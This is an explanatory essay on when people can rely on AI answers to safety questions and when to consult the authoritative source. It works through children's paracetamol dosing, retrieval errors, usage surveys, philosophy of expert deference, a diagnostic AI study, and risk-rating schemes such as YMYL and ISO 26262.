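# When to rely on an AI answer to a safety question, and when to go to the authoritative source

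## Safety questions, authoritative sources and AI answers

A safety question is one where acting on a wrong answer could injure or kill someone. Examples include how much paracetamol to give a 14 kg child, when the tide will cover a causeway, what kind of mushroom someone has picked for supper, and whether an evacuation order covers a particular street. People used to get these answers from a label, a telephone line, a printed table or the radio. Since chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022, many people have asked them instead. The usual advice, which AI companies also give, is to check anything important with the source responsible for it. But nobody checks everything, so people still have to decide which questions are important enough.

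The parent of the 14 kg child has three main sources of information. The first is the medicine's label and leaflet, along with a pharmacist and, for an overdose, a poison centre (a telephone service whose staff advise on poisonings). The second is a search engine, which returns a page of links for the parent to choose from. The third is an AI answer (text that a language model writes in reply to a question), from a chatbot or the box at the top of the search page.

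The right volume of liquid paracetamol for a child depends partly on the strength of the liquid. Healthify's *Paracetamol for children*, a dosing chart from New Zealand, lists 8 mL for a child of 13 to 14 kg if the liquid contains 120 mg of paracetamol per 5 mL, and 4 mL if it contains 250 mg per 5 mL. Either way the child gets about 200 mg. A parent who gives 8 mL of the stronger liquid gives 400 mg, and one who gives 4 mL of the weaker liquid gives less than 100 mg. Too much paracetamol, at once or over several days, can damage a child's liver.

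Other health services give slightly different figures. In Britain, the NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* bases the dose mainly on age. For children of two and three, the usual age at this weight, it gives 7.5 ml of the weaker liquid, or 180 mg. It reserves the stronger liquid for children of six and over. The Irish health service's chart for prescribers, HSE's *Weight-based Dosing of Paracetamol in Children* (2024), uses 15 mg per kilogram, or 210 mg for this child, and cautions that its figures may differ from those on the packet. The health services' doses all fall between 180 and 210 mg, but mixing up the bottles gives a dose far outside that range. An answer of "8 mL" that doesn't state the strength could therefore be the right dose from one bottle but double the dose from another.

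### What makes a source authoritative

A body or document is an authoritative source if the people responsible for it have the data or expertise behind an answer, have a duty to keep the answer correct, give others a way to report mistakes, and are accountable for errors. An official crest suggests that these conditions hold but doesn't guarantee it.

The instructions for children's paracetamol in Britain meet all four criteria. The manufacturer knows what is in the bottle, and the regulator approves the wording on the packet. The NHS page gives the dates of its last review (2 October 2025) and the next one due (October 2028). It directs parents to the NHS 111 helpline if they have given too much, and to the Yellow Card website to report side effects. If the label is wrong, parents can sue the company and question the regulator.

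The British regulator's notice *Paracetamol* (2011) shows why a published answer has to be kept right. Until that year, the recommended doses for children came in wide age bands, each with a choice of 5 mL or 10 mL, so a light child whose parent chose the larger amount could get more than the child needed. The regulator narrowed the bands and set a single dose for each. It kept age as the guide because dosing by weight, though standard in hospitals, is not always practical for parents at home. New packets were to reach the shops by the end of the year, and until then parents were to follow the packet they had. A page on children's doses that nobody revised after the 2011 change is out of date, even if an official body published it.

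Authoritative sources in other fields meet the same conditions. A hydrographic office computes a tide table from long records of sea level at a named port and issues a new one each year. A tsunami or avalanche warning centre has instruments and staff on duty who can issue or cancel an alert. A poison centre has toxicologists and records of earlier cases. The maker of a gas heater or a car jack tested the product, wrote the manual, and must amend the manual or recall the product if a fault is found. Drug makers also write instructions. Those for Children's Panadol, a brand of paracetamol, set the dose by the child's weight, and by age only if the parent does not know the weight.

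Authority of this kind covers a narrow range of questions. The NHS page has little authority on a bottle bought in Auckland and none on tides. Individuals can have this authority as well as institutions. An experienced member of a mushroom society who has the specimen in hand, and is willing to identify it and stand by the identification, may meet more of the conditions than a ministry web page that no one maintains.

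### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. Training produces a very large set of numbers that encode patterns in the text, but no stored copy of the dosing chart that the model could open.

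When thousands of pages state a fact the same way, the most likely next word is usually also the true one. A child's dose of liquid medicine is harder to get right because it varies with the strength of the liquid, the country and the year. The training text therefore contains many different doses in nearly identical sentences, some of them outdated and others wrong. That text also stops at a certain date, so a model relying on training alone has no information about a label that changed last month.

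A model's prediction can be wrong even when its training text was right. A hallucination is a false statement that a model writes as fluently as a true one. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of research on AI and medicines, describes hallucinations as plausible but inaccurate. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, write that a user may believe a chatbot "knows" when it only generates "statistically plausible responses". A wrong dose reads as smoothly as a right one, so a parent cannot identify the error from the writing.

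Many products add a step before the writing begins. In retrieval, the system turns the question into one or more searches, fetches web pages or documents, and places passages from them in front of the model together with the question. This is a real improvement for anything recent or precise, because a model with the correct chart in front of it can copy the figure and need not reconstruct it. But retrieval also opens new ways to fail. The search may bring back the Irish chart for prescribers when the parent needs the British packet, or a page from before a revision, or a stranger's recollection on a forum. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of questions about medicines in Thailand, Copilot cited the NHS and Drugs.com but also Pantip, a Thai discussion forum. The other two chatbots cited nothing at all, which left a reader with no page to open. (All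 three did poorly on medicines for children.)

In the last step, the model writes its reply a word at a time from the question, its training and any search results. It can keep "8 mL" but drop "of the 120 mg/5 mL liquid", or combine the dose from one page with the dosing interval from another. It can also put a link beside a sentence that the linked page does not support. This mistake is the hardest to notice because a link looks like evidence that somebody has already checked the claim.

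None of these steps supplies a fact missing from the question. If the parent did not mention the liquid's strength, the system has to ask for it, cover both cases, or assume one. Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke University who studies patients' conversations with chatbots, is concerned about replies that lack this kind of context. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* describes such replies as technically correct but medically inappropriate.

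### Chatbots, AI Overviews and health products

People get AI answers from several kinds of product. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take any question, so people can ask about a recipe and a suspected overdose in the same place. Chatbot users have chosen to ask an AI, but an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results, appears without the user asking for it.

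Dedicated health products are newer. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that answers can use their test results and history. More than 260 physicians had given feedback on the models' answers over two years. The announcement also states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

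A connected health record can supply some of what a user's question leaves out, such as an allergy or a second medicine, but it can also introduce errors. OpenAI warns in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that a medicine may stay on a user's list after the user has stopped taking it, and advises checking important details against the original source.

Among people with early access, more than 70% of health conversations took place in ChatGPT outside the separate health space, often because a health question came up during another task, such as planning meals. In July, OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use the connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. For users who give that permission, there is now little distinction between the general chatbot and the health product.

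### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI tools or chatbots for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Far more had used doctors and other professionals (80%) or search engines (68%), though some of the people searching will have read an AI summary without looking for one. In May 2026, another KFF poll found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

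Other surveys give other figures, mostly because they asked something else or asked earlier:

| Survey | Fieldwork | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | October 2025 | 22% get health information from chatbots at least sometimes |
| West Health and Gallup | October to December 2025 | 25% have used AI for health information or advice |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 32% have done so in the past year |
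| KFF | May 2026 | 29% do so at least monthly |

The Pew figure comes from Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, and West Health (2026) estimated that its own 25% represents more than 66 million people. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the company's own survey, in which three in five American adults had used AI for their health or healthcare within three months. That is nearly double KFF's share for a whole year, and the independent polls are the safer guide.

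In a YouGov survey, only 8% of Americans turned to AI first for health information. In KFF's winter poll, 65% of those who used it said a major reason was to get quick or immediate information. About one in five said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and a similar share cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users who had asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In the newest survey, Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 3,488 adults in late June. People used chatbots for purposes ranging from diagnosis to understanding lab results, and nearly all of those who did so found the information helpful. However, these are users' own judgments, and people can also find a confident wrong answer helpful.

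OpenAI's counts of its own traffic are worldwide and much larger. In January 2026 the company reported that more than 40 million people a day, and over 230 million a week, asked ChatGPT health questions. By July the weekly figure had passed 300 million. OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If clinics open only on weekdays, those hours make up 45 of the 168 in a week, so questions spread evenly around the clock would give almost the same result. The figure therefore doesn't show unusually high demand at night, but it does mean that most questions arrive when the surgery is closed and people can still check the packet or call the helpline.

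It is unknown how many of these are safety questions. OpenAI's totals include diet plans and nearly two million messages a week about health insurance. The closest polling figure is from KFF, which found that 16% of American adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. Wrongly deciding against care can cause serious harm. There is no comparable count for questions about tides, mushrooms or evacuation orders.

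People's use of AI is also a poor measure of how much they believe it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier research on automation in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is acting on what it produces. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that in the Gallup survey, only 4% of those who used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy, yet the equivalent of about 14 million adults had skipped a provider visit after using it.

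## Why an AI answer should not take the place of the responsible source

The people in the Gallup survey who skipped a visit to a provider after using AI let its answer take the place of a professional's. The argument against doing this with a safety question has five premises:

1. Some errors cannot be undone.
2. An AI answer drawn from a source adds its own chance of error to the source's.
3. The body responsible for a piece of information corrects it, recalls it if necessary, and answers for it.
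4. A reader usually cannot see the error in a wrong AI answer.
5. One widely used model can repeat the same error to millions of people.

If these hold, someone who has a safety question and can reach the authoritative source should not act on an AI answer instead. They can still use AI to find or understand the source. For example, a parent with a bottle of liquid paracetamol can ask a chatbot what "mg per 5 mL" means, which helpline takes calls about overdoses, or how to explain the instructions in Polish to a visiting grandmother, but should get the number of millilitres from the label.

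### Lasting errors and added errors

People usually learn which sources to rely on by trying them, but this is dangerous when an error cannot be undone. A cook who follows a bad recipe loses a dinner and knows better next time, but someone who eats the wrong wild mushroom may die. A run of good answers beforehand is weak evidence, since a system that is wrong 3% of the time will still get ten questions in a row right about 74% of the time. The risk of irreversible harm does not by itself favour either source, because a misprinted label can hurt a child as badly as a chatbot's wrong answer can. Some serious errors are reversible if someone notices them soon enough. Doctors can treat a paracetamol overdose, for example, and treatment works best early.

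A model that answers from an official source adds its own chance of error to the source's. Suppose, for illustration, that an official table is right 99.9% of the time and that a model answering from it reports it faithfully 97% of the time. If every unfaithful report is wrong, the model's answers are right about 96.9% of the time (0.999 × 0.97). In 1,000 questions, the table would be wrong about once and the model about 31 times. Almost all of the model's errors come from misreporting the table, so even a perfect table would raise its accuracy only to 97%.

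An unfaithful report can also be right, if the source was wrong and the model put it right. Call the source's accuracy *s*, the share of faithful reports *f*, and the accuracy of the remaining answers, where the model departs from the source, *c*. If the source is equally accurate in both groups, the share of the model's answers that are right is

*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *c*

An AI model is more accurate than its source only if, on the questions where their answers differ, the model is right more often than the source. That is close to impossible when the source is a table that is right 99.9% of the time. Even a model that corrected every error in the table would be right only 97.1% of the time if 3% of its answers differed from the table, because most of those answers would replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

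The condition is much easier to meet when the source doesn't fit the question well. Someone who takes four medicines has four accurate leaflets, but perhaps none of them covers that combination. A model that retrieves all four can compare them. It can also discard an outdated page, or adapt general advice for adults to a person with one kidney. If the general advice suits 80% of readers and a model adapts it correctly 90% of the time, people should prefer the adapted answer to the leaflet. But adapting advice is also part of a pharmacist's job, so the leaflet is the wrong comparison for anyone who can ask a pharmacist.

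The arithmetic so far also assumes that the reader makes no mistakes. Tired parents misread charts, and some will do so more often than a model gets the answer wrong. Suppose a parent picks the wrong row 5% of the time and the model is wrong 3% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, a parent who asks the model and also reads the chart gets two wrong figures only 0.15% of the time, and when just one figure is wrong, the parent can see that the two don't match. Real mistakes are less independent, because a parent who has just read "8 mL" on a screen may go looking for 8 mL in the chart. Using both is still safer than using either alone.

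### Who corrects a wrong answer

When the British regulator narrowed the age bands for children's paracetamol in 2011, the new doses went onto every packet. A manufacturer that finds a fault in one batch can identify and recall that batch. AI companies can distribute corrections faster, since a fix to a model can reach all its users within hours, whereas the new packets took months to reach the shops. However, a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no fixed text to correct. To warn the people who received last week's wrong answer, the company would have to search their private conversations for it.

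Companies also differ in what they are responsible for. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a drug maker could not disclaim the use of its own dosing table to set doses.

Accountability puts pressure on a source to find its errors and gives it a procedure for removing them, and over the years both make the information better. It does not guarantee that any particular answer is true. For example, the wide age bands were official until the regulator changed them. Accountability can also make a body too cautious, since a helpline that would be blamed for a missed emergency has a reason to send callers to hospital when in doubt.

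### What a novice can judge

People had trouble seeing experts' errors long before AI. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no opinions in the field to test their claims against. A parent is in this position when a chatbot gives a dose of 8 mL and a chart gives 4 mL.

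Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The arguments are hard to use because they depend largely on claims that only specialists can assess. A novice can still notice which expert answers every objection, and Goldman accepts this as some sign of superior knowledge. But he warns against relying on quick, smooth responses, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give without knowing more. Chatbots respond quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so the way they respond is almost no evidence that they are right.

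Credentials and track records are more useful than interests for judging a source, because drug makers and AI companies both profit, one from sales and the other from use. A medicine's packet names the manufacturer, who had to satisfy a regulator before selling it. An AI answer usually doesn't name anyone who had to meet such a requirement, although published tests give the model some track record. But a record in one subject is little evidence of reliability in another. A high score on medical cases, for example, is no evidence that the model is right about tides.

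In one of Goldman's examples, a person resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car, and has some reason to believe the descriptions. That reason disappears when the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A language model answering from training alone is in the speaker's position when someone asks about tonight's evacuation order, because it has no access to the order. Retrieval can give the model current information, but the user still has to check whether it came from the right source.

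Most parents would question a dose of 80 mL of medicine for a small child, but few would question 8 mL when the right dose is 4 mL. They would also miss that error on an official page, but thousands of pharmacists, nurses and other parents see the same page, and any of them can report the mistake. A chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, often someone who asked because they didn't know the answer.

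The premise about millions of users is the weakest of the five as advice to an individual. An error that reached one in ten thousand of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would reach 30,000 people. Regulators and companies should care about that, but the number of users doesn't change the odds for any one parent. Errors in official tables also spread widely.

When many people use the same chatbot, counting their opinions can mislead. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that reaches a listener from four people who all accepted it uncritically. He argues that the number of believers adds little support in either case. Likewise, the answers of three friends who asked the same chatbot are closer to one opinion than to three. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind these examples is not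 true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. So a second opinion can be worth something without being wholly independent. But if a parent asks the same model the same question twice, getting the same dose both times is little reassurance.

### Replacing one's own reasons and replacing the source

Philosophers also disagree about what a person should do after identifying an expert. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) takes the most deferential position. Under her preemption thesis, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". This reason is also content-independent, meaning that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Deference is justified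 by the person's own careful judgment that following the authority is more likely to give them a belief that will survive their later reflection.

The case for preemption is that mixing a weaker judgment with a stronger one leads to more mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a patient in 60. A patient who always follows the doctor is right 95 times. If the patient instead follows a hunch in 20 cases, chosen without regard to who is more likely to be right, and the doctor in the other 80, the patient is right about 88 times.

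The patient could do better by choosing those 20 cases well, for example by overruling a doctor who has overlooked an allergy. Several critics think preemption requires people to discard too much. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) rejects any general policy, whether of adding the authority's reasons to one's own or of replacing one's own with them.

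Whether an AI system can be an authority of this kind depends partly on the definition. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions, which excludes language models if they have no beliefs. Grundmann's later essay *Experts* discusses functional definitions, including one on which an expert is someone who can help laypeople gain knowledge. A machine might meet that definition. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks that some AI systems may already qualify as authorities, because what matters is being reliably better placed than the user to know the answer.

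However, Lange rejects preemption for AI. Users who know that a system performs well may assume that it has already considered whatever they know themselves. If the system supplies only a verdict, they may give up their own reasons and get none in return. Lange also argues that AI systems lack the clear signs of failure that human experts show when they hesitate, contradict themselves or break the rules of their profession. Chatbots are a partial exception, since they can express doubt and will give reasons for anything on request. But the model generates its doubts and reasons in the same way as its answer, so neither a lack of doubt nor the presence of reasons is good evidence that the answer is right.

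Lange instead proposes that users defer by default to an AI system that has earned authority, except in four situations: the question falls outside the field in which the system was validated; there is evidence of bias or repeated errors; a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees; or the user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider. For example, a parent may know the strength of the liquid but not have mentioned it.

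However, the rule works only for people who consult the other authority or already know its view. A parent who never looks at the label won't learn that it disagrees with the chatbot, and under the rule, the parent should then defer to the chatbot. The default also applies only to systems with sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to tell when to stop deferring. Lange expects few current systems to meet these conditions. Narrow systems that read medical images come close, but a general chatbot takes questions on every subject, so it is hard to say what its validated field is.

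This debate is mostly about whether an expert's view should replace the novice's own reasons. The parent must also choose between the label and an AI answer that may be a report of the label. Even someone who fully accepts preemption can defer to the label rather than the AI answer. Zagzebski's thesis gives special weight to what an authority believes, and a second-hand report has that weight only if it accurately conveys that belief.

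### When the AI does better than the doctor

A stronger objection is that AI is sometimes more accurate than the responsible professional. The best recent evidence is a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

The study imitated the way a doctor works through a case. Many medical AI systems receive all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO first selects questions about the patient's history and identifies what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, analyzes the results, and orders more if needed, revising its hypotheses throughout.

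DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check the reasoning for consistency. One patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone pursued nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C, and found scurvy. The panel's members are no more independent of each other than Goldman's guru and followers, yet giving one of them the job of disagreeing seems to have helped, which supports Coady.

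The test had two sets of cases: 304 very hard ones from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and a separate set of more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Typical emergency | 80% | 47% |

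A version of the system designed to save money scored 81% on the hard cases. The system scored nearly four times as high as doctors working without references, about the same ratio that an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported. Doctors scored 14 points higher when they could look things up.

The physicians were generalists working alone. The study did not test specialists or teams, who usually handle cases as hard as those in the journal. The emergency set is therefore the more informative comparison, and the AI scored 33 points higher than the physicians on it.

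Little of this advantage depends on equipment that the public lacks. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the 2025 version of the study, the ordinary model also accounted for most of the accuracy. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% alone, at an estimated $7,850 per case in tests and other costs, while MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at $2,397 or 85.5% at $7,184.

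The study shows that AI, given accurate information about a patient, can reason towards a diagnosis better than many doctors can alone. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when a layperson types a question at home. The simulation supplied examination findings and test results whenever the system asked for them. A person at home can't order a vitamin C test or reliably report on their own reflexes, and may not mention the gastric bypass. An Oxford trial found that people using chatbots identified conditions far less often than the chatbots did alone. Each case in the simulation also had an expected diagnosis, whereas many aches people ask about turn out to have no identifiable cause. The study did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will use the system and researchers will compare its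 assessments with physicians' independent ones, but EconoTimes reports no start date.

Making a diagnosis also differs from looking up the dose on a bottle or the time of high water. A diagnosis has to be worked out, because no existing document contains it. The arithmetic about faithful reporting therefore hardly applies here, and a doctor would be wrong to dismiss the system's suggestion because it came from a machine. The dose or the time of high water is already in a label or a table, so someone only has to copy it correctly, and better reasoning adds nothing.

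Even for diagnosis, a score of 80% leaves one case in five wrong, and somebody has to find out which. A doctor can examine the patient, treat them, see that the treatment is failing, and think again. So a patient whose chatbot suggests scurvy should take the suggestion to a doctor and ask for the test. The doctor doesn't always have to be more accurate than the chatbot to be the responsible source. An AI system would also meet the conditions for an authoritative source if a company validated it for a defined set of questions, kept it correct, took reports of mistakes, and accepted liability for its answers.

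### When there is no doctor to ask

Many people who ask a chatbot have no doctor available. Сизов reports that Dominic King, who runs health at Microsoft AI, called the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in delivering care. For people who turn to AI because they cannot afford a doctor's visit, the realistic alternatives are a web search or nothing.

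This objection is correct when the person cannot reach the responsible source. The argument applies only to sources the person can reach, and it does not show that ignorance is safer than an AI answer. Someone without insurance who describes chest pain to a chatbot and learns that it could be a heart attack is better off for having asked. The answer should also direct them to a source that is open to them, such as an emergency department.

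A web search shows who published each result, which gives a novice some of Goldman's evidence about credentials and interests, but the novice then has to choose among the links and understand what they say. A chatbot selects and explains the information for the reader, and it can ask a follow-up question. But if its answer names no sources, the reader loses the evidence about who is behind it. Someone with no doctor can recover much of that evidence by asking the chatbot for the relevant official page and opening it.

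The objection that some people cannot afford a doctor applies to fewer safety questions than it seems to, because for many of them the responsible source is not a doctor. A parent can read the dose of a medicine on the bottle. Poison centres in the United States and the NHS 111 line in Britain give free advice by phone, including at night. Radio stations broadcast evacuation orders for free. People who cannot afford an appointment can still use all of these sources, and a chatbot can help by directing them there.

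### When the official source is wrong

Official sources are sometimes wrong, out of date, or disputed by other experts, but this is a reason to prefer an AI answer only if the model has drawn on a better source. A model that retrieves a page containing an error will usually repeat the error, and a model that learned from many copies of the page may repeat it long after the publisher has corrected the original.

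A reader who doubts an official page can check it against one from another responsible body. The British, Irish and New Zealand health services publish separate paracetamol charts that give nearly the same dose for a 14 kg child. The services rely on much of the same pharmacology, so they are not fully independent, but each has its own staff and is responsible for getting its own chart right. If one chart said 400 mg by mistake, a reader could catch the error by comparing it with the other two. A chatbot can help to find and compare the charts, but if it gives a figure that none of them contains, the parent should call a pharmacist before giving the dose.

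## Sorting questions by what a wrong answer would cost

A parent should call a pharmacist about a doubtful dose, but nobody needs to call anyone about washing jeans. Most questions fall somewhere between these two, and the best time to place a question is before reading the AI answer. An answer that describes something as generally safe makes the danger feel remote, whether or not the answer is right. People can place a question by asking five things about it, in this order:

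1. How bad is the worst plausible result of acting on a wrong answer?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Will the error show itself before it does harm?
4. Does the right answer depend on this person, place or hour?
5. Who else bears the risk?

This sorting considers only the harm a wrong answer could plausibly cause. Bad advice about washing jeans could in theory lead to a flooded kitchen and an electrocution, but that is too unlikely to count.

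Whether the harm from a wrong answer can be undone often depends on how soon someone notices the error. A person who has taken too much paracetamol, for example, may feel well for the first day and so delay seeking treatment. By contrast, a mistake in a bread recipe only produces a flat loaf.

The fourth question is more about how likely an error is than how much harm it would do. Ibuprofen relieves pain everywhere, but the time when the tide covers a causeway varies by place and day, so a model has more ways to get it wrong.

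A walker alone on a hill may choose to risk relying on a forecast, but a teacher with twenty pupils can't make that choice for them.

The first three answers show whether a question is trivial, grave or borderline. A question is trivial, and an AI answer is enough, if the worst plausible result is small or easy to put right. It is grave, and needs the authoritative source, if the result could be death or lasting injury and the error would probably stay hidden until too late. Everything else is borderline, and the last two answers show whether it is closer to trivial or grave. Whether to check the answer to a borderline question depends largely on how much trouble checking would be. These categories don't apply once someone has collapsed or can't breathe, when the only thing to do is call an ambulance.

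### Your Money or Your Life

Google sorts web pages in a similar way. Thousands of contract workers, called raters, judge the quality of its search results. Google uses their scores to measure how well its search works, not to move individual pages up or down. The raters' manual, *General Guidelines* (2025), sets very high standards for pages on "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, where content could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining YMYL*, still described the edition of 11 September 2025 as current in October 2026.

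The manual treats YMYL as a spectrum. In its examples, tsunami evacuation routes are clearly YMYL, a weather forecast may be, and the winners of music awards are not. Advice on when to go to the emergency room is clearly YMYL, how often to replace a toothbrush is in between, and how often to wash jeans is at the harmless end. Under its tests for doubtful cases, a topic is probably YMYL if a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, or if even minor inaccuracies could cause harm. It probably isn't if most people would be content to ask their friends.

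These tests are a good first pass because they take seconds and need no medical knowledge. According to the manual, many or most topics are not YMYL, so readers shouldn't have to check everything. Google had to narrow the category for this to be true. According to Rijo, the 2013 definition included any page people used for a monetary transaction, which, taken literally, covered most online shops. The current definition depends on how much harm the content could do.

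For safety questions, the category is still too wide because it includes investing and voting. It is also too coarse because it sorts topics by what happens to most readers. The manual places weather forecasts in the middle because a slightly wrong forecast does no harm in most situations, but the same error could endanger someone about to take a small boat out to sea.

In its manual, Google does partly divide topics between people with experience and experts. It accepts tips about pillows from people who have slept badly in pregnancy, but leaves the choice of safe sleep medication to experts. It values a forum where liver cancer patients describe how they are coping, but wants experts to describe the treatments and the life expectancy under each.

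### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers have a method that takes more account of the situation. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is the second edition of the part that covers rating hazards. Engineers imagine a fault, such as a lane-keeping system that steers too little, and give it three ratings. The same ratings can describe a question:

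| Rating | For a fault in a car | For a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S0 to S3) | How badly it could hurt people, from no injuries to fatal ones | The worst plausible injury to anyone if the person acts on it |
| Exposure (E0 to E4) | How likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault is dangerous | How likely the person is to be in a situation where the error can do harm |
| Controllability (C0 to C3) | How hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm in time | How hard it is for someone to notice the error and correct it in time |

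Another table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level, from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards that ordinary quality management can handle are rated QM, which is below A. The American road-safety agency NHTSA reproduces the table in a report on lane-centring systems. When all three ratings are at least 1, their sum gives the same level as the table. A sum of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

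The same question about when to cross a tidal causeway can get different ratings depending on the asker's situation. For a driver about to cross with only a chatbot's crossing time, a reasonable rating would be S3, E4 and C3, which makes a D. If the driver stops to read a board of official crossing times at the water's edge, controllability improves to C1 and the level drops to B. Someone who asks out of curiosity and will probably never go there might rate S3, E1 and C3, which makes an A.

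In NHTSA's analysis of a car that steers itself but relies on the driver to watch the road, too little steering rated a B if the driver was paying attention and a D if not. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about a dose is like the attentive driver because, unlike most parents, a pharmacist would probably notice a wrong figure.

The three ratings don't include the chance that the part will fail. The level sets how dependable the part has to be, and engineers must then show that it is dependable enough. Sorting a question likewise sets how reliable the answer must be, and the reliability of AI answers to such questions matters only after that.

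Much of the rating is guesswork, however. The standard describes a situation as normally controllable if at least 90% of drivers can usually avoid harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* objects that this doesn't specify which drivers or how often "usually" is. Exposure also varies by location, since a driver is much more likely to meet black ice on a bridge in Manitoba than in Florida.

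Guesswork can also make a deadly hazard look minor. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) gives the example of a car leaving a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control on. The system may fail to slow the car, which could then hit the one in front. The severity is S3, but cars spend little time on such ramps (E2), and the standard's examples assume that drivers cope easily when a driving aid is unavailable (C0 or C1), so the hazard is rated QM. The evidence for that assumption is unclear, and experience with automation in aircraft cockpits gives reason to doubt it. The standard reduces the effect of such errors by requiring engineers to keep the worst level from any scenario. Where good data are missing, Van Eikema Hommes regards severity alone as the most conservative measure, and the aviation industry's standard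 for aircraft software already uses only severity.

People at home have no data on how often they would catch a chatbot's mistake, and they can easily feel sure that they would. They should therefore sort questions by severity first, and move one down only for a concrete reason, such as the board beside the causeway. But severity shouldn't be the only test. A mistake about food, ladders or electricity can kill, and someone who treats every question about them as grave will soon tire of checking and stop.

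### Stakes and knowledge

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Since then philosophers have asked whether the stakes affect only what people should do, or also what they know. The best-known examples are a pair of cases that Keith DeRose published in 1992. Fantl and McGrath quote both in *Pragmatic Encroachment*.

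Keith and his wife drive to their bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their wages, and see long queues inside as they pass. Keith was there two weeks ago on a Saturday, when it was open until noon. In one version of the story, little depends on when they deposit the money, so he says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow and suggests driving home. In the other, a large and important cheque will bounce unless the money is in their account before Monday, and his wife points out that banks do change their hours. He is as confident as in the first version, but he says he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure. His evidence is the same in both versions, and both replies seem true.

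According to DeRose, the word "know" sets a higher standard when more is at stake, so the two replies don't contradict each other. Jason Stanley thinks the stakes change knowledge itself. He thinks they also change a person's evidence, because he counts everything a person knows as evidence. Fantl and McGrath agree with him about knowledge but not about evidence. They point out that offering someone a large bet that a die will land on six doesn't change the probability of a six.

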